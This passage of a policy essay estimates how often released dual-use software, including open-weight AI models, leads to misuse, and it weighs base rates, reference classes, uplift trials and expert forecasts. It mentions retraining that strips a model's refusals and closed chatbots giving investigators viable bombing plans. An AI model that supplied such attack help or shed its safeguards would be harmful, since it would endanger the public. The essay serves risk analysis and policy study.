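| Misuse | Limit of five years, adding Cobalt Strike and dropping LLaMA as too recent | 6 of 8 | 70% |
| Feared harm | Limit of three years | 3 of 8 | 40% |
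| Feared harm | Deepfakes graded on sexual abuse | 5 of 8 | 60% |
| Feared harm | Face-swapping code, DeepNude and Stable Diffusion counted separately, graded on elections | 4 of 10 | 42% |
| Feared harm | The same three counted separately, graded on sexual abuse | 7 of 10 | 67% |
| Feared harm | All attack code as one case, both text generators as one | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| Feared scale | Deepfakes graded on sexual abuse | 3 of 8 | 40% |

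The rate depends more on which feared misuse is counted than on how the cases are grouped. Splitting deepfake tools into three cases lowers the rate if the feared misuse was a stolen election and raises it if it was sexual abuse. Someone could therefore get a high or low rate without misstating any facts.

### Where forecasters went wrong

Forecasters mostly predicted the right harm for single-purpose tools. They were right about Hidden Tear, Mirai, EternalBlue and published exploits, and wrong only about SATAN. Among the four general-purpose releases (PGP, deepfake tools, GPT-2 and LLaMA), the main fear has come true only for PGP, and even there officials did not foresee ransomware. Open-weight language models are also general-purpose, so their worst misuse may be one that few people are discussing. Sometimes a person made the right forecast and the audience ignored it, as when Citron described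 the abuse of a journalist to a committee that had met to discuss elections.

Forecasters were worse at predicting the victims. Officials worried about the police, but ransomware gangs locked hospitals' computers. Lawmakers expected deepfakes to target candidates, but abusers mostly chose private women and, later, schoolgirls. The attacks on a games network and on Ukraine also hit unrelated companies. This pattern holds for every release in the table that led to very large harm and had a forecast to grade. Hidden Tear is an exception, since its few victims were the ordinary users its critics had in mind.

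Some forecasts expected misuse too early and others too late. Officials were early about encryption, since unreadable wiretaps first appeared in the US courts' figures 15 years after Freeh's testimony. Predictions of fabricated campaign footage were about eight years early. But an open model came close to Mythos Preview sooner than Lambert had expected, and criminals had ARTEX before the main warnings about it. The four releases of ready-to-run attack tools, Hidden Tear, Mirai, EternalBlue and ARTEX, all led to misuse within three months. Most forecasts gave no date, so many can't be graded on timing.

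Past lags between release and misuse may also be too long to apply to new releases. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and the first exploit for it on GitHub fell from 6 days in 2023 and 2024 to 1 day in 2025. Every documented lag is also an upper limit, because earlier misuse may have gone unnoticed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study of 138 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2023, on average five days after disclosure. The study's researchers called that figure conservative because companies rarely publish the date of the first attack.

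The scale of misuse fell short of what people feared for six of the eight releases, though the sexual abuse that followed deepfake tools was vast. But forecasters who had learned from SATAN and Hidden Tear to discount every alarm would have badly underestimated EternalBlue, which did more damage in dollars than the others combined.

### Why eight cases mislead

These releases are not a random sample. Some are famous because they caused alarm, and others because criminals used them. PGP, SATAN, GPT-2 and LLaMA belong to the first group, and only one of the four led to documented misuse within three years. Hidden Tear, Mirai and EternalBlue belong to the second, and all three led to documented misuse in that time. The 60 percent therefore depends partly on how many releases of each kind are on the list.

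Studies of famous releases leave out thousands of quiet ones, which could make misuse look much more common than it is. Suppose programmers publish 1,000 dual-use tools and criminals misuse 50 of them. Twenty of the misused tools become famous, and so do five of the harmless ones because somebody raised an alarm about them. A researcher who studies only the 25 famous tools will find that 80 percent were misused, when the true rate is 5 percent.

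The eight cases are also not independent, so they contain less information than eight unrelated ones would. The growth of ransomware gangs increased the demand for both Hidden Tear and Cobalt Strike, and GPT-2 and LLaMA may both have caused little trouble because early models were weak. Warnings can also change the outcome. The CERT Coordination Center examined SATAN before its release and published what it could detect. If administrators closed those holes, their preparation made the original fear look unfounded.

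A single event can dominate the average loss. If all the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya is attributed to EternalBlue, losses that have a dollar estimate and have been traced to a release average about $1.75 billion across the eight releases. Without EternalBlue, the average for the other seven is about $400,000, nearly all of it from Sony's loss in the Dyn attack. Neither average describes a typical release, and a ninth case could change both.

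### Two larger samples

Data on published exploits are less affected by the selection problem, because researchers start from a full list of vulnerabilities, including those nobody attacked. In the 2020 study by Jacobs and colleagues, attackers had tried to exploit 22 percent of the vulnerabilities with public exploit code, far below the 60 percent for the eight famous releases. A single exploit is narrower than PGP or Stable Diffusion, so the two rates measure different things, but the releases' fame probably explains much of the gap.

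The larger sample doesn't yield one fixed rate either.

| What counts as exploitation | Share of published vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Any attempt that sensors recorded, 2016–2022 | 6.4% |
| Recorded use within 12 months of publication | 3.7% |
| A place on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities | Under 0.75% |
| Attacks that reached more than 1 in 100 organisations | About 0.4% |

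The 6.4 percent comes from the 2023 study by Jacobs and colleagues. They could not separate researchers' probes from criminals' attacks, though they think the probes are few. The 12-month figure is 921 of 25,159 vulnerabilities in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019). *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) gives the share on the government's list, and cites Kenna Security's finding that only 6 percent of exploited vulnerabilities ever reached more than 1 in 100 organisations. The last row is 6.4 percent multiplied by 6 percent, which is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different data.

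The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can also fall because firms disclose more of them, even if the number exploited stays the same. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American firms that received Claude Mythos Preview early mainly with Chinese firms that could not get it. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the American firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and the exploited share fell by 0.9 percentage points. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change relative to large non-Chinese firms.

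Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 14 of them. If AI helps the firm disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the rate falls from 1.4 to about 0.6 percent. A forecaster who applied the old rate to the new total would expect attackers to exploit 35. Mosk found that most of the decline was in vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting when they became public, which suggests that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. The study can't show whether users installed the fixes, and the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

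The sample of offensive tools is much weaker. Litvak's survey is the largest in this record, but its size is uncertain. Information Security Buzz (2020) gives a total of 129 tools, while The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes 109, made up of 80 projects that he checked against malware samples and 29 that he added from security companies' reports. Tools listed because of a reported attack can't help estimate how often attackers adopt tools. The other projects were "leading" ones, according to the summary in Virus Bulletin's *The OST map*, so the list favours well-known tools. None of these accounts gives the share that attackers adopted.

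Litvak (2020) wrote in *Advanced Pasta Threat* that very little evidence supported either side of the argument over publishing offensive security tools. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* nevertheless asserts that attackers eventually pick up every offensive tool released. Without a time limit or a list of tools, nobody could disprove this, because attackers might still adopt a tool they have ignored for ten years.

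Counts of attackers' servers suggest that misuse is concentrated in a few tools. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that in 2020 researchers at Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling at least 80 families of malware. Cobalt Strike ran on 1,441 of them and Metasploit on 1,122, together about a quarter. Popular tools may also attract attackers who want to stay anonymous. Litvak told The Daily Swig that the espionage group Turla broke in with Metasploit because its traces could have come from anyone. Investigators would have learned more about the attacker from a failed attempt with an obscure tool.

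### The reference class problem

A vulnerability with a Metasploit module belongs to several classes. Its chance of exploitation is 6.4 percent if it counts simply as a published vulnerability, and about 22 percent if it counts as one with public code. Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers tried to exploit 60.5 percent of vulnerabilities with Metasploit modules in December 2022 alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: an event can be classified in countless ways, and its probability depends on the classification.

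This objection is usually aimed at the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival accounts of probability face versions of it as well, at least if they are informative enough to guide reasoning. On his view, probabilities are fundamentally conditional. A release has one probability of harm given that it is an encryption tool and another given that it is a hacking tool, but it may have no unconditional probability of harm.

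For vulnerabilities, a forecaster can use the narrowest reference class that still has many members. Narrow classes of software releases have only one or two members, so people argue about which past cases the new one resembles, and each side tends to find that it resembles the cases that support its conclusion. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis".

A supporter of open weights could compare GLM-5.3 with PGP. Both gave everyone an ability that officials wanted to restrict, honest people need both to defend themselves, and nobody can withdraw either after release. A sensible question for any such release is whether criminals will use it to do serious, measurable harm within five years. PGP did not lead to such harm, so a reference class containing only PGP has 0 cases out of 1, and Laplace's rule gives GLM-5.3 a probability of (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 33 percent. The supporter can add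 that officials' fears were exaggerated and that the government eventually gave up most of its export controls on encryption.

An opponent could compare GLM-5.3 with penetration-testing kits, because it writes exploits, runs inside agents like ARTEX, and appeals to criminals for the same reasons it appeals to professional testers. Within five years of each kit's release, a gang was robbing banks with Cobalt Strike and spies were using ARTEX against foreign ministries. Since both kits were misused, the rule of succession gives a (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75 percent chance of similar misuse for GLM-5.3. The opponent could add that vetting and takedowns did little to stop the attackers.

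The model is the same in both calculations, and neither side has made a factual error. With so few real cases, the two imaginary cases that Laplace's rule adds strongly affect the estimates. The class that includes Cobalt Strike fits this question better than the encryption class, because GLM-5.3 could cause break-ins the same way Cobalt Strike did, by helping an intruder through a network, while PGP only hid what criminals were already doing. The encryption class would be a better guide to whether governments can keep a useful technology scarce once it is public. Choosing a class by how the harm would happen, before looking up its rate, makes it harder to pick the class that gives a preferred answer.

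### The case for starting with base rates

People who reject every reference class still have to base their forecasts on something, usually the details of the case. Kahneman's curriculum team did that and was wrong by years. A base rate at least gives everyone the same starting point. Someone who thinks the next open-weight release has a 95 percent chance of causing harm on the feared scale, or a 1 percent chance, has to explain why their estimate is so far from the 30 percent base rate.

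The rates for the different classes range from 33 to 75 percent, so a forecast for GLM-5.3 depends heavily on whether it more closely resembles encryption or penetration-testing kits. Any confident number is suspect until someone settles that question.

Where outcomes are plentiful, forecasters can use data to work out which similarities between cases matter, instead of arguing about whether a new case resembles PGP. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, for example, is trained on past attacks to find which features of a vulnerability help predict exploitation. Jacobs and colleagues tested it on data from December 2022. One possible cut-off, which balanced missed attacks against needless patching, flagged 3.5 percent of all published vulnerabilities. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5 percent of the flagged vulnerabilities within the next 30 days, and these made up 67.8 percent of all vulnerabilities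 attacked in that time. The system's predicted probabilities also closely matched how often attacks followed.

### What a systematic sample would require

To measure how often the feared misuse of released software happened, researchers would have to choose a set of releases to study before looking at any outcomes, such as every security tool published on GitHub in a given year or every model above a certain size uploaded to Hugging Face. They would sample releases from that set at random, including those that drew little attention, and collect forecasts written at the time of release. They would then search equally hard for misuse of each release over the same period, and have people who had not seen the forecasts assess the evidence.

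Measuring how often misuse followed release would require a large sample. If the rate were about 6 percent, estimating it to within 3 percentage points would take about 240 releases. Showing that a disaster follows fewer than 1 percent of releases would take about 300 releases without one. To estimate marginal risk, researchers would also need comparable tools that developers kept private, which are hard to find because developers seldom announce what they decided not to publish.

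Misuse of models run on private computers would still be hard to detect, so investigators would have to record which model an intruder used whenever they could find out. Hugging Face hosts more than enough models for a sample of this size, but very few can write exploits as well as GLM-5.3.

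## How open-weight AI differs from the earlier cases

By Flyvbjerg's rule, a forecaster needs evidence of a real difference before departing from the base rate. People have named at least five differences between open-weight models and earlier releases. Four of these are reasons to expect more harm than the base rates suggest. One model can help with many kinds of harm, it supplies skill that users of older tools already needed, its users can retrain it, and nobody can patch some of the things it might help to attack, above all the human body. The fifth is a reason to expect less harm, because open-weight models need expensive hardware and most earlier tools did not.

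### Which past technologies are a good guide?

*With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argues that the lessons of earlier software releases apply to open AI models with little adjustment. It says security specialists generally agree that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers will often get such tools anyway. CISA separates harms that the person running a model intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms that person wants to avoid, such as a security flaw in a hospital's model. Openness helps with the unwanted harms because outsiders can look for the flaw. CISA concedes that malicious users will get around many protections against intended harms, and it recommends separate defences for each harm, such as writing software with fewer flaws to begin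 with.

The consensus cited for the claim that attackers would get the tools anyway is an opinion, and Litvak found very little evidence for or against it. The claim holds for some past releases but not others. Mirai's operators already had Bashlight, but the criminals who used EternalBlue had nothing like it until it leaked.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, had warned against this kind of borrowing four years earlier. They noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute used the language of computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and one of the Brown University students who copied the model complained that software flaws usually stay secret for only about a month. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked instead what makes a publication more useful to attackers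 or to defenders. It matters whether each group would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it can apply it, and for defenders it also matters whether a fix exists and how easily it can spread.

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. In other fields, publication helps defenders much less. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only full remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. If scientists had published methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s, they would have helped countries build nuclear bombs and done almost nothing to help anyone defend against them.

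Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was more like the locks than the software, because it imitates people and so exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Programs that detect AI output only partly solve the problem, since attackers can run their own fakes through the detector and keep the ones that pass. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security. They did not weigh the other benefits of publishing.

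Their argument has held up for some harms and not for others. Sexual deepfakes are a clear case of a harm with no patch. Text generators exploited social habits too, yet GPT-2 led to very little misuse, which suggests that a missing patch matters only if enough people want to attack. Hacking is harder to place. GLM-5.3 can be used to attack software, the field where disclosure works best, but publishing its weights is quite unlike disclosing a flaw. Disclosure shows a software maker what to fix, while published weights let every user search for flaws privately, and only honest users will report what they find.

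RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, focusing on how governments controlled each of them. Vermeer calls encryption a cautionary tale. Like AI models, encryption software is information with both commercial and military uses. US export controls probably slowed its spread, but motivated users got it anyway. The controls also cost American companies sales and left weak "export-grade" ciphers in products. Researchers were still finding the resulting vulnerabilities in 2023.

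Vermeer adds that the national security risks of encryption were probably smaller than those people now consider for AI. His comparison is therefore good evidence that software spreads despite controls, but it offers little evidence about how much harm follows. Supporters of open weights sometimes treat it as settling both questions.

Old warnings are hard to judge by their outcomes, as the nuclear case shows. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten ever have. He may have been too pessimistic, or the treaties that such fears led to may have worked. Those treaties relied on controlling physical things such as fissile material. A model's weights are a file, so the nearest equivalent for AI is the chips that run the model.

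### The five differences

An open-weight model has more uses than a program like Hidden Tear, so it can cause harm in more ways. If a model could lead to five harms, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent. But the harms aren't independent, because a model too weak for one task will often be too weak for the others. Some of the earlier cases, such as encryption and image generators, also had many uses. The rate of harm estimated from those cases should probably go up for open-weight models, but by less than this calculation suggests. A forecaster would do better to estimate each harm separately.

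The argument about skill is stronger because, as Litvak found, attackers mostly avoid difficult tools. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a piece of published knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Ready-to-run code extends the zone to people with very little skill, and an AI agent extends it further because it also decides what to do when something fails. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects people with basic technical knowledge to attempt attacks that were previously beyond them. Part of his evidence is that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90 percent on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, but the test did not measure what a novice could do with the model's help.

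Like open-weight AI, DeepNude and Metasploit replaced skill, yet novices with ready-made attack code have mostly achieved little. Amateurs also lack more than skill. A ransomware novice, for example, still has to collect the money without getting caught.

Retraining an open-weight model is partly like modifying earlier dual-use software. Criminals repaired Hidden Tear's weak encryption and added exploits to Mirai, and users can strip the refusals from a model in much the same way. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to their own work. The amount of ability that retraining can add does seem new, as the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

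Hardware, by contrast, makes large open models harder for casual users to misuse than earlier software. Anyone with a home computer could run Hidden Tear, but the price of a server for a model like GLM-5.3 pushes casual users towards hosted services that could monitor them. A serious gang can still afford the server, and small language models tend to gain the abilities of large ones after a delay. Vermeer warns that governments may be unable to control the relevant hardware if dangerous models can be made on general-purpose machines. The cost of hardware therefore seems to delay misuse more than prevent it.

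Another difference is that some of the possible harms cannot be patched. Some viruses have no vaccine, and a vaccine for a new one takes months at best. One counterargument is that software patches protect less than people assume, since WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released one. Biology also has barriers that software lacks. An attacker has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. These barriers are good reasons to think an attack unlikely, but they would not limit the damage if one succeeded. None of the twelve releases in the record involved biology, so their base rates are nearly useless for forecasting biological attacks.

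### A formula for added harm

The differences matter through their effect on three quantities. In the simplest form:

added harm = people who would try × (chance of success with the tool − chance without it) × damage per success

The bracket is uplift measured as a difference instead of a ratio. Here are two cases for one year, and every input is invented.

| | Many low-skilled fraudsters | A few people attempting mass murder |
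|---|---|---|
| People who would try | 100,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with the model | 4% | 0.11% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | 1,000,000 deaths |
| Added harm | $60 million | 10,000 deaths |

The expected loss from the fraudsters is 100,000 × 0.03 × $20,000, or $60 million. For the would-be killers, it is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 deaths. Even at a low value of $1 million per life, the expected loss from the would-be killers is more than 160 times as large.

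The fraud would be visible every day, while the mass killing would almost certainly not happen in any given year. If ten people each have a 0.11 percent chance of succeeding in a year, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1.1 percent a year, and there is a 90 percent chance that a decade passes with no attack. Someone reviewing the record after ten years would probably see plenty of fraud and no mass murder, and might conclude that only the fraud had been worth worrying about. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is not evidence of safety. This is slightly overstated, because ten years without an attack would be evidence against a large annual risk, though hardly any against a risk of 1 percent.

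The expected deaths from the killers depend almost entirely on numbers that nobody knows. They fall to 1,000 if one person would try instead of ten, and to zero if the model gives no uplift.

The formula also assumes that a release doesn't change how many people attempt the misuse, but Hidden Tear attracted people who would otherwise have stayed out of ransomware. If the model brings in 50,000 extra fraudsters, the added harm is (150,000 × 0.04 − 100,000 × 0.01) × $20,000, or $100 million instead of $60 million. A forecaster would also have to subtract the harm that defenders prevent with the same model to get a net figure.

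### What the uplift experiments have found

The bracket in the formula is the part researchers can measure. In an early attempt, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND compared plans for a biological attack written with and without a language model in 2024, and found no statistically significant improvement. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security warned the same year that AI could speed up such work by helping people troubleshoot failed experiments. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that the two groups used different methods and looked at different outcomes, so both could be right. A model might not improve a written plan but still help someone work out why an experiment failed.

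Later studies showed the same split. In spring 2025, leading models outperformed expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio reported in early 2026 that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices with only the Internet.

When the non-profit Active Site tested novices in a laboratory, the advantage nearly vanished. In the summer of 2025, it randomly assigned 153 people to use either language models or the Internet alone for eight weeks, on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. About 5.2 percent of the model group (four people) completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of the Internet-only group (five people). The model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling those tasks, the researchers estimated that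 models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

This is the best evidence so far that chatting with an AI model doesn't give people laboratory skills, but it comes from a small trial of a rare outcome. The 95 percent interval for the difference in completion runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. In the invented example above, an uplift of a tenth of a percentage point led to 10,000 expected deaths. A trial would need nearly 20,000 people to reliably detect an increase of that size, from 0.01 to 0.11 percent. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind the ones people can download now.

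*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) returns to studying planning, with tighter controls. Non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, with the target, weapon and budget fixed in each scenario. In every scenario except the nuclear one, the attacker worked alone with $7,500 and aimed for at least 100 casualties. These controls make the plans easier to compare, but a study of this type can still only measure how good a plan looks on paper.

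The exposed databases of ARTEX operators are in some ways more informative about hacking than a laboratory trial, because the operators were real criminals attacking real targets. But the databases have no control group, so they can't show what the same people would have managed without AI.

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained one version on biological tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges. Both remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the retrained model was perhaps slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release gpt-oss.

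This is the right test for a model that users can retrain, because it measures something close to the worst version others could make. But OpenAI had an interest in the result, and outsiders will keep finding better training methods for as long as the weights exist. The comparison with other open models also faces the objection that small steps add up.

Closed models have already set a high baseline for help with ordinary terrorist attacks. On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable attack plans, including for bombings in American cities. Former members of Boko Haram told the researcher Antonia Juelich that the group began using AI years ago (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional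 attacks about as seriously as chemical and biological ones. If all four services will help plan a bombing, an open-weight model adds little to that risk.

### What forecasters expect

For a 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models came to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4 percent if companies also kept such models closed and well guarded and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

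Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level before 2030, but by the institute's own test, one had done so by April 2025. The experts therefore greatly underestimated how fast capability would advance, and their higher estimate already applies wherever the safeguards are missing. Their estimates of harm have not yet been tested against outcomes, and may be more or less accurate than their timing. The survey's 0.4 percent estimate also assumed both closed models and DNA screening, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction comes from keeping weights private.

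In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the effect of releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expects around 100,000 more deaths a year than if such models stayed closed and well guarded, with a lot of uncertainty. He attributes nearly all of these deaths to an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year of a pandemic like COVID-19.

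If a pandemic killed 30 million people, the number he attributes to COVID-19, an annual chance of 0.1 percent would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to be about 0.33 percent, or some pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19, and he does say that the distribution has a heavy tail. The institute's experts forecast a rise of 1.2 percentage points, which would also give 100,000 deaths a year if the average epidemic killed about 8 million people. The two estimates are compatible, but both depend on guesses about how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

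A reader of Greenblatt's essay objected on this point. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas on how terrorists could do great damage cheaply, and people sent in plenty, yet terrorists hardly ever carry out such attacks. The history of biological terrorism supports the objection. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons despite having money and scientists, and then turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, though according to CTC Sentinel (2026) they greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet. Greenblatt accepts that there are few potential bioterrorists, but doubts that anyone can be confident there are none. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

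He thinks the deaths alone would make such a release harmful, but that open models may reduce a larger danger, the loss of human control over AI, because outside researchers can study them and the public can see what AI can do. So he would campaign neither for nor against these releases. Another reader replied that safety researchers mostly use small open models and have barely touched the largest ones. If that is still true, the benefit he sees in open releases is smaller than he assumed, at least for the most capable models.

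The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper, Juelich and others, 15 October 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack using AI for cyber, biological or chemical terrorism may occur. "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from AI laws. Casper, who explained the reasoning in an interview (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*), expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction rules out only closed models with good safeguards, so it would be right about most imaginable incidents. It is still worth recording, because a major attack using a well-guarded closed model would show that the usual advice to developers is inadequate.

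The institute also put broader questions to a regular panel in May and June 2026. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Proven forecasters said 70 percent and the general public 35 percent. Both expert groups thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which gives the experts an overall estimate of roughly 16 percent for that date. These figures cover more than misuse, since the causes the panel thought most likely included errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They are also not comparable with the Belfer threshold. If terrorists had caused the $14 billion of damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, it would count as a major event for Casper but not for the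 panel.

Cybercrime is the one subject on which the panel had a long series of past figures to work from. Americans reported losses of $10.3 billion to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate of about 27 percent a year, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Anyone who quotes the $70 billion forecast as alarming should know that it is below this trend, though the experts may expect growth to slow for reasons other than AI.

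| Forecast | Estimate | What it mostly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 (Forecasting Research) | $46 billion to $70 billion | Past losses, adjusted by judgement |
| A major AI-driven event by 2050 (Forecasting Research) | 62% | Reasoning about capability and dependence on AI |
| A human-caused epidemic, per year (the 2025 survey) | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% | History for the lower figure, reasoning about capability for the rise |
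| Deaths from open release (Greenblatt) | About 100,000 a year | Reasoning about capability, with COVID-19 for scale |
| The first major AI-enabled attack (Belfer Center) | Nine predictions about how, not how likely | Current evidence about models and safeguards |

Historians of terrorism, who start from what terrorists have done, tend to be calmer about AI. Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have favoured cheap, reliable and adaptable technology over sophisticated inventions, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects AI's effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. This is reference class forecasting, which is less reliable when the conditions behind past cases change. Terrorists avoided sophisticated weapons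 partly because those were expensive and unreliable in amateur hands, and a capable model might change that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, presents dangerous capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk. With such a risk, the historians could easily be right about the next ten years and still underestimate the expected harm.

### Time to prepare

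Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in April 2025 that governments should stop assuming they can prevent dangerous AI abilities from spreading. The first model with a new ability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Keeping everyone else from catching up would take increasingly harsh controls. But the delay before others can match the model cheaply is predictable enough to plan around. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer and argues for using it to make the ability less harmful once it is widespread.

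The announcement of Mythos Preview came close to being a test of this idea. Defenders had a little under 150 days between then and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If organisations needed the average of 53 days that Kenna Security measured to install patches, that left perhaps three months to find flaws and write the patches. Some organisations never patch, though, such as those still running unsupported versions of PHP.

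The buffer is also getting shorter, judging by the UK institute's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. A few months may be long enough to fix a good deal of software, but not to pass a law on DNA screening, equip laboratories to detect a new virus, or build vaccine factories. Greenblatt thinks much stricter screening, with checks on who is buying, could remove most of the biological risk while models are only helping amateurs, but would not be enough once they can help design new weapons. Preparation for biological misuse therefore has to begin before any model has the dangerous ability, based on a forecast.

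Toner's argument depends on someone noticing when the buffer starts. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, saw what it could do and told people. If a developer doesn't run the tests or keeps the results to itself, defenders lose part of the time they could have used. If the first developer to reach a new ability publishes the weights immediately, there is no buffer.
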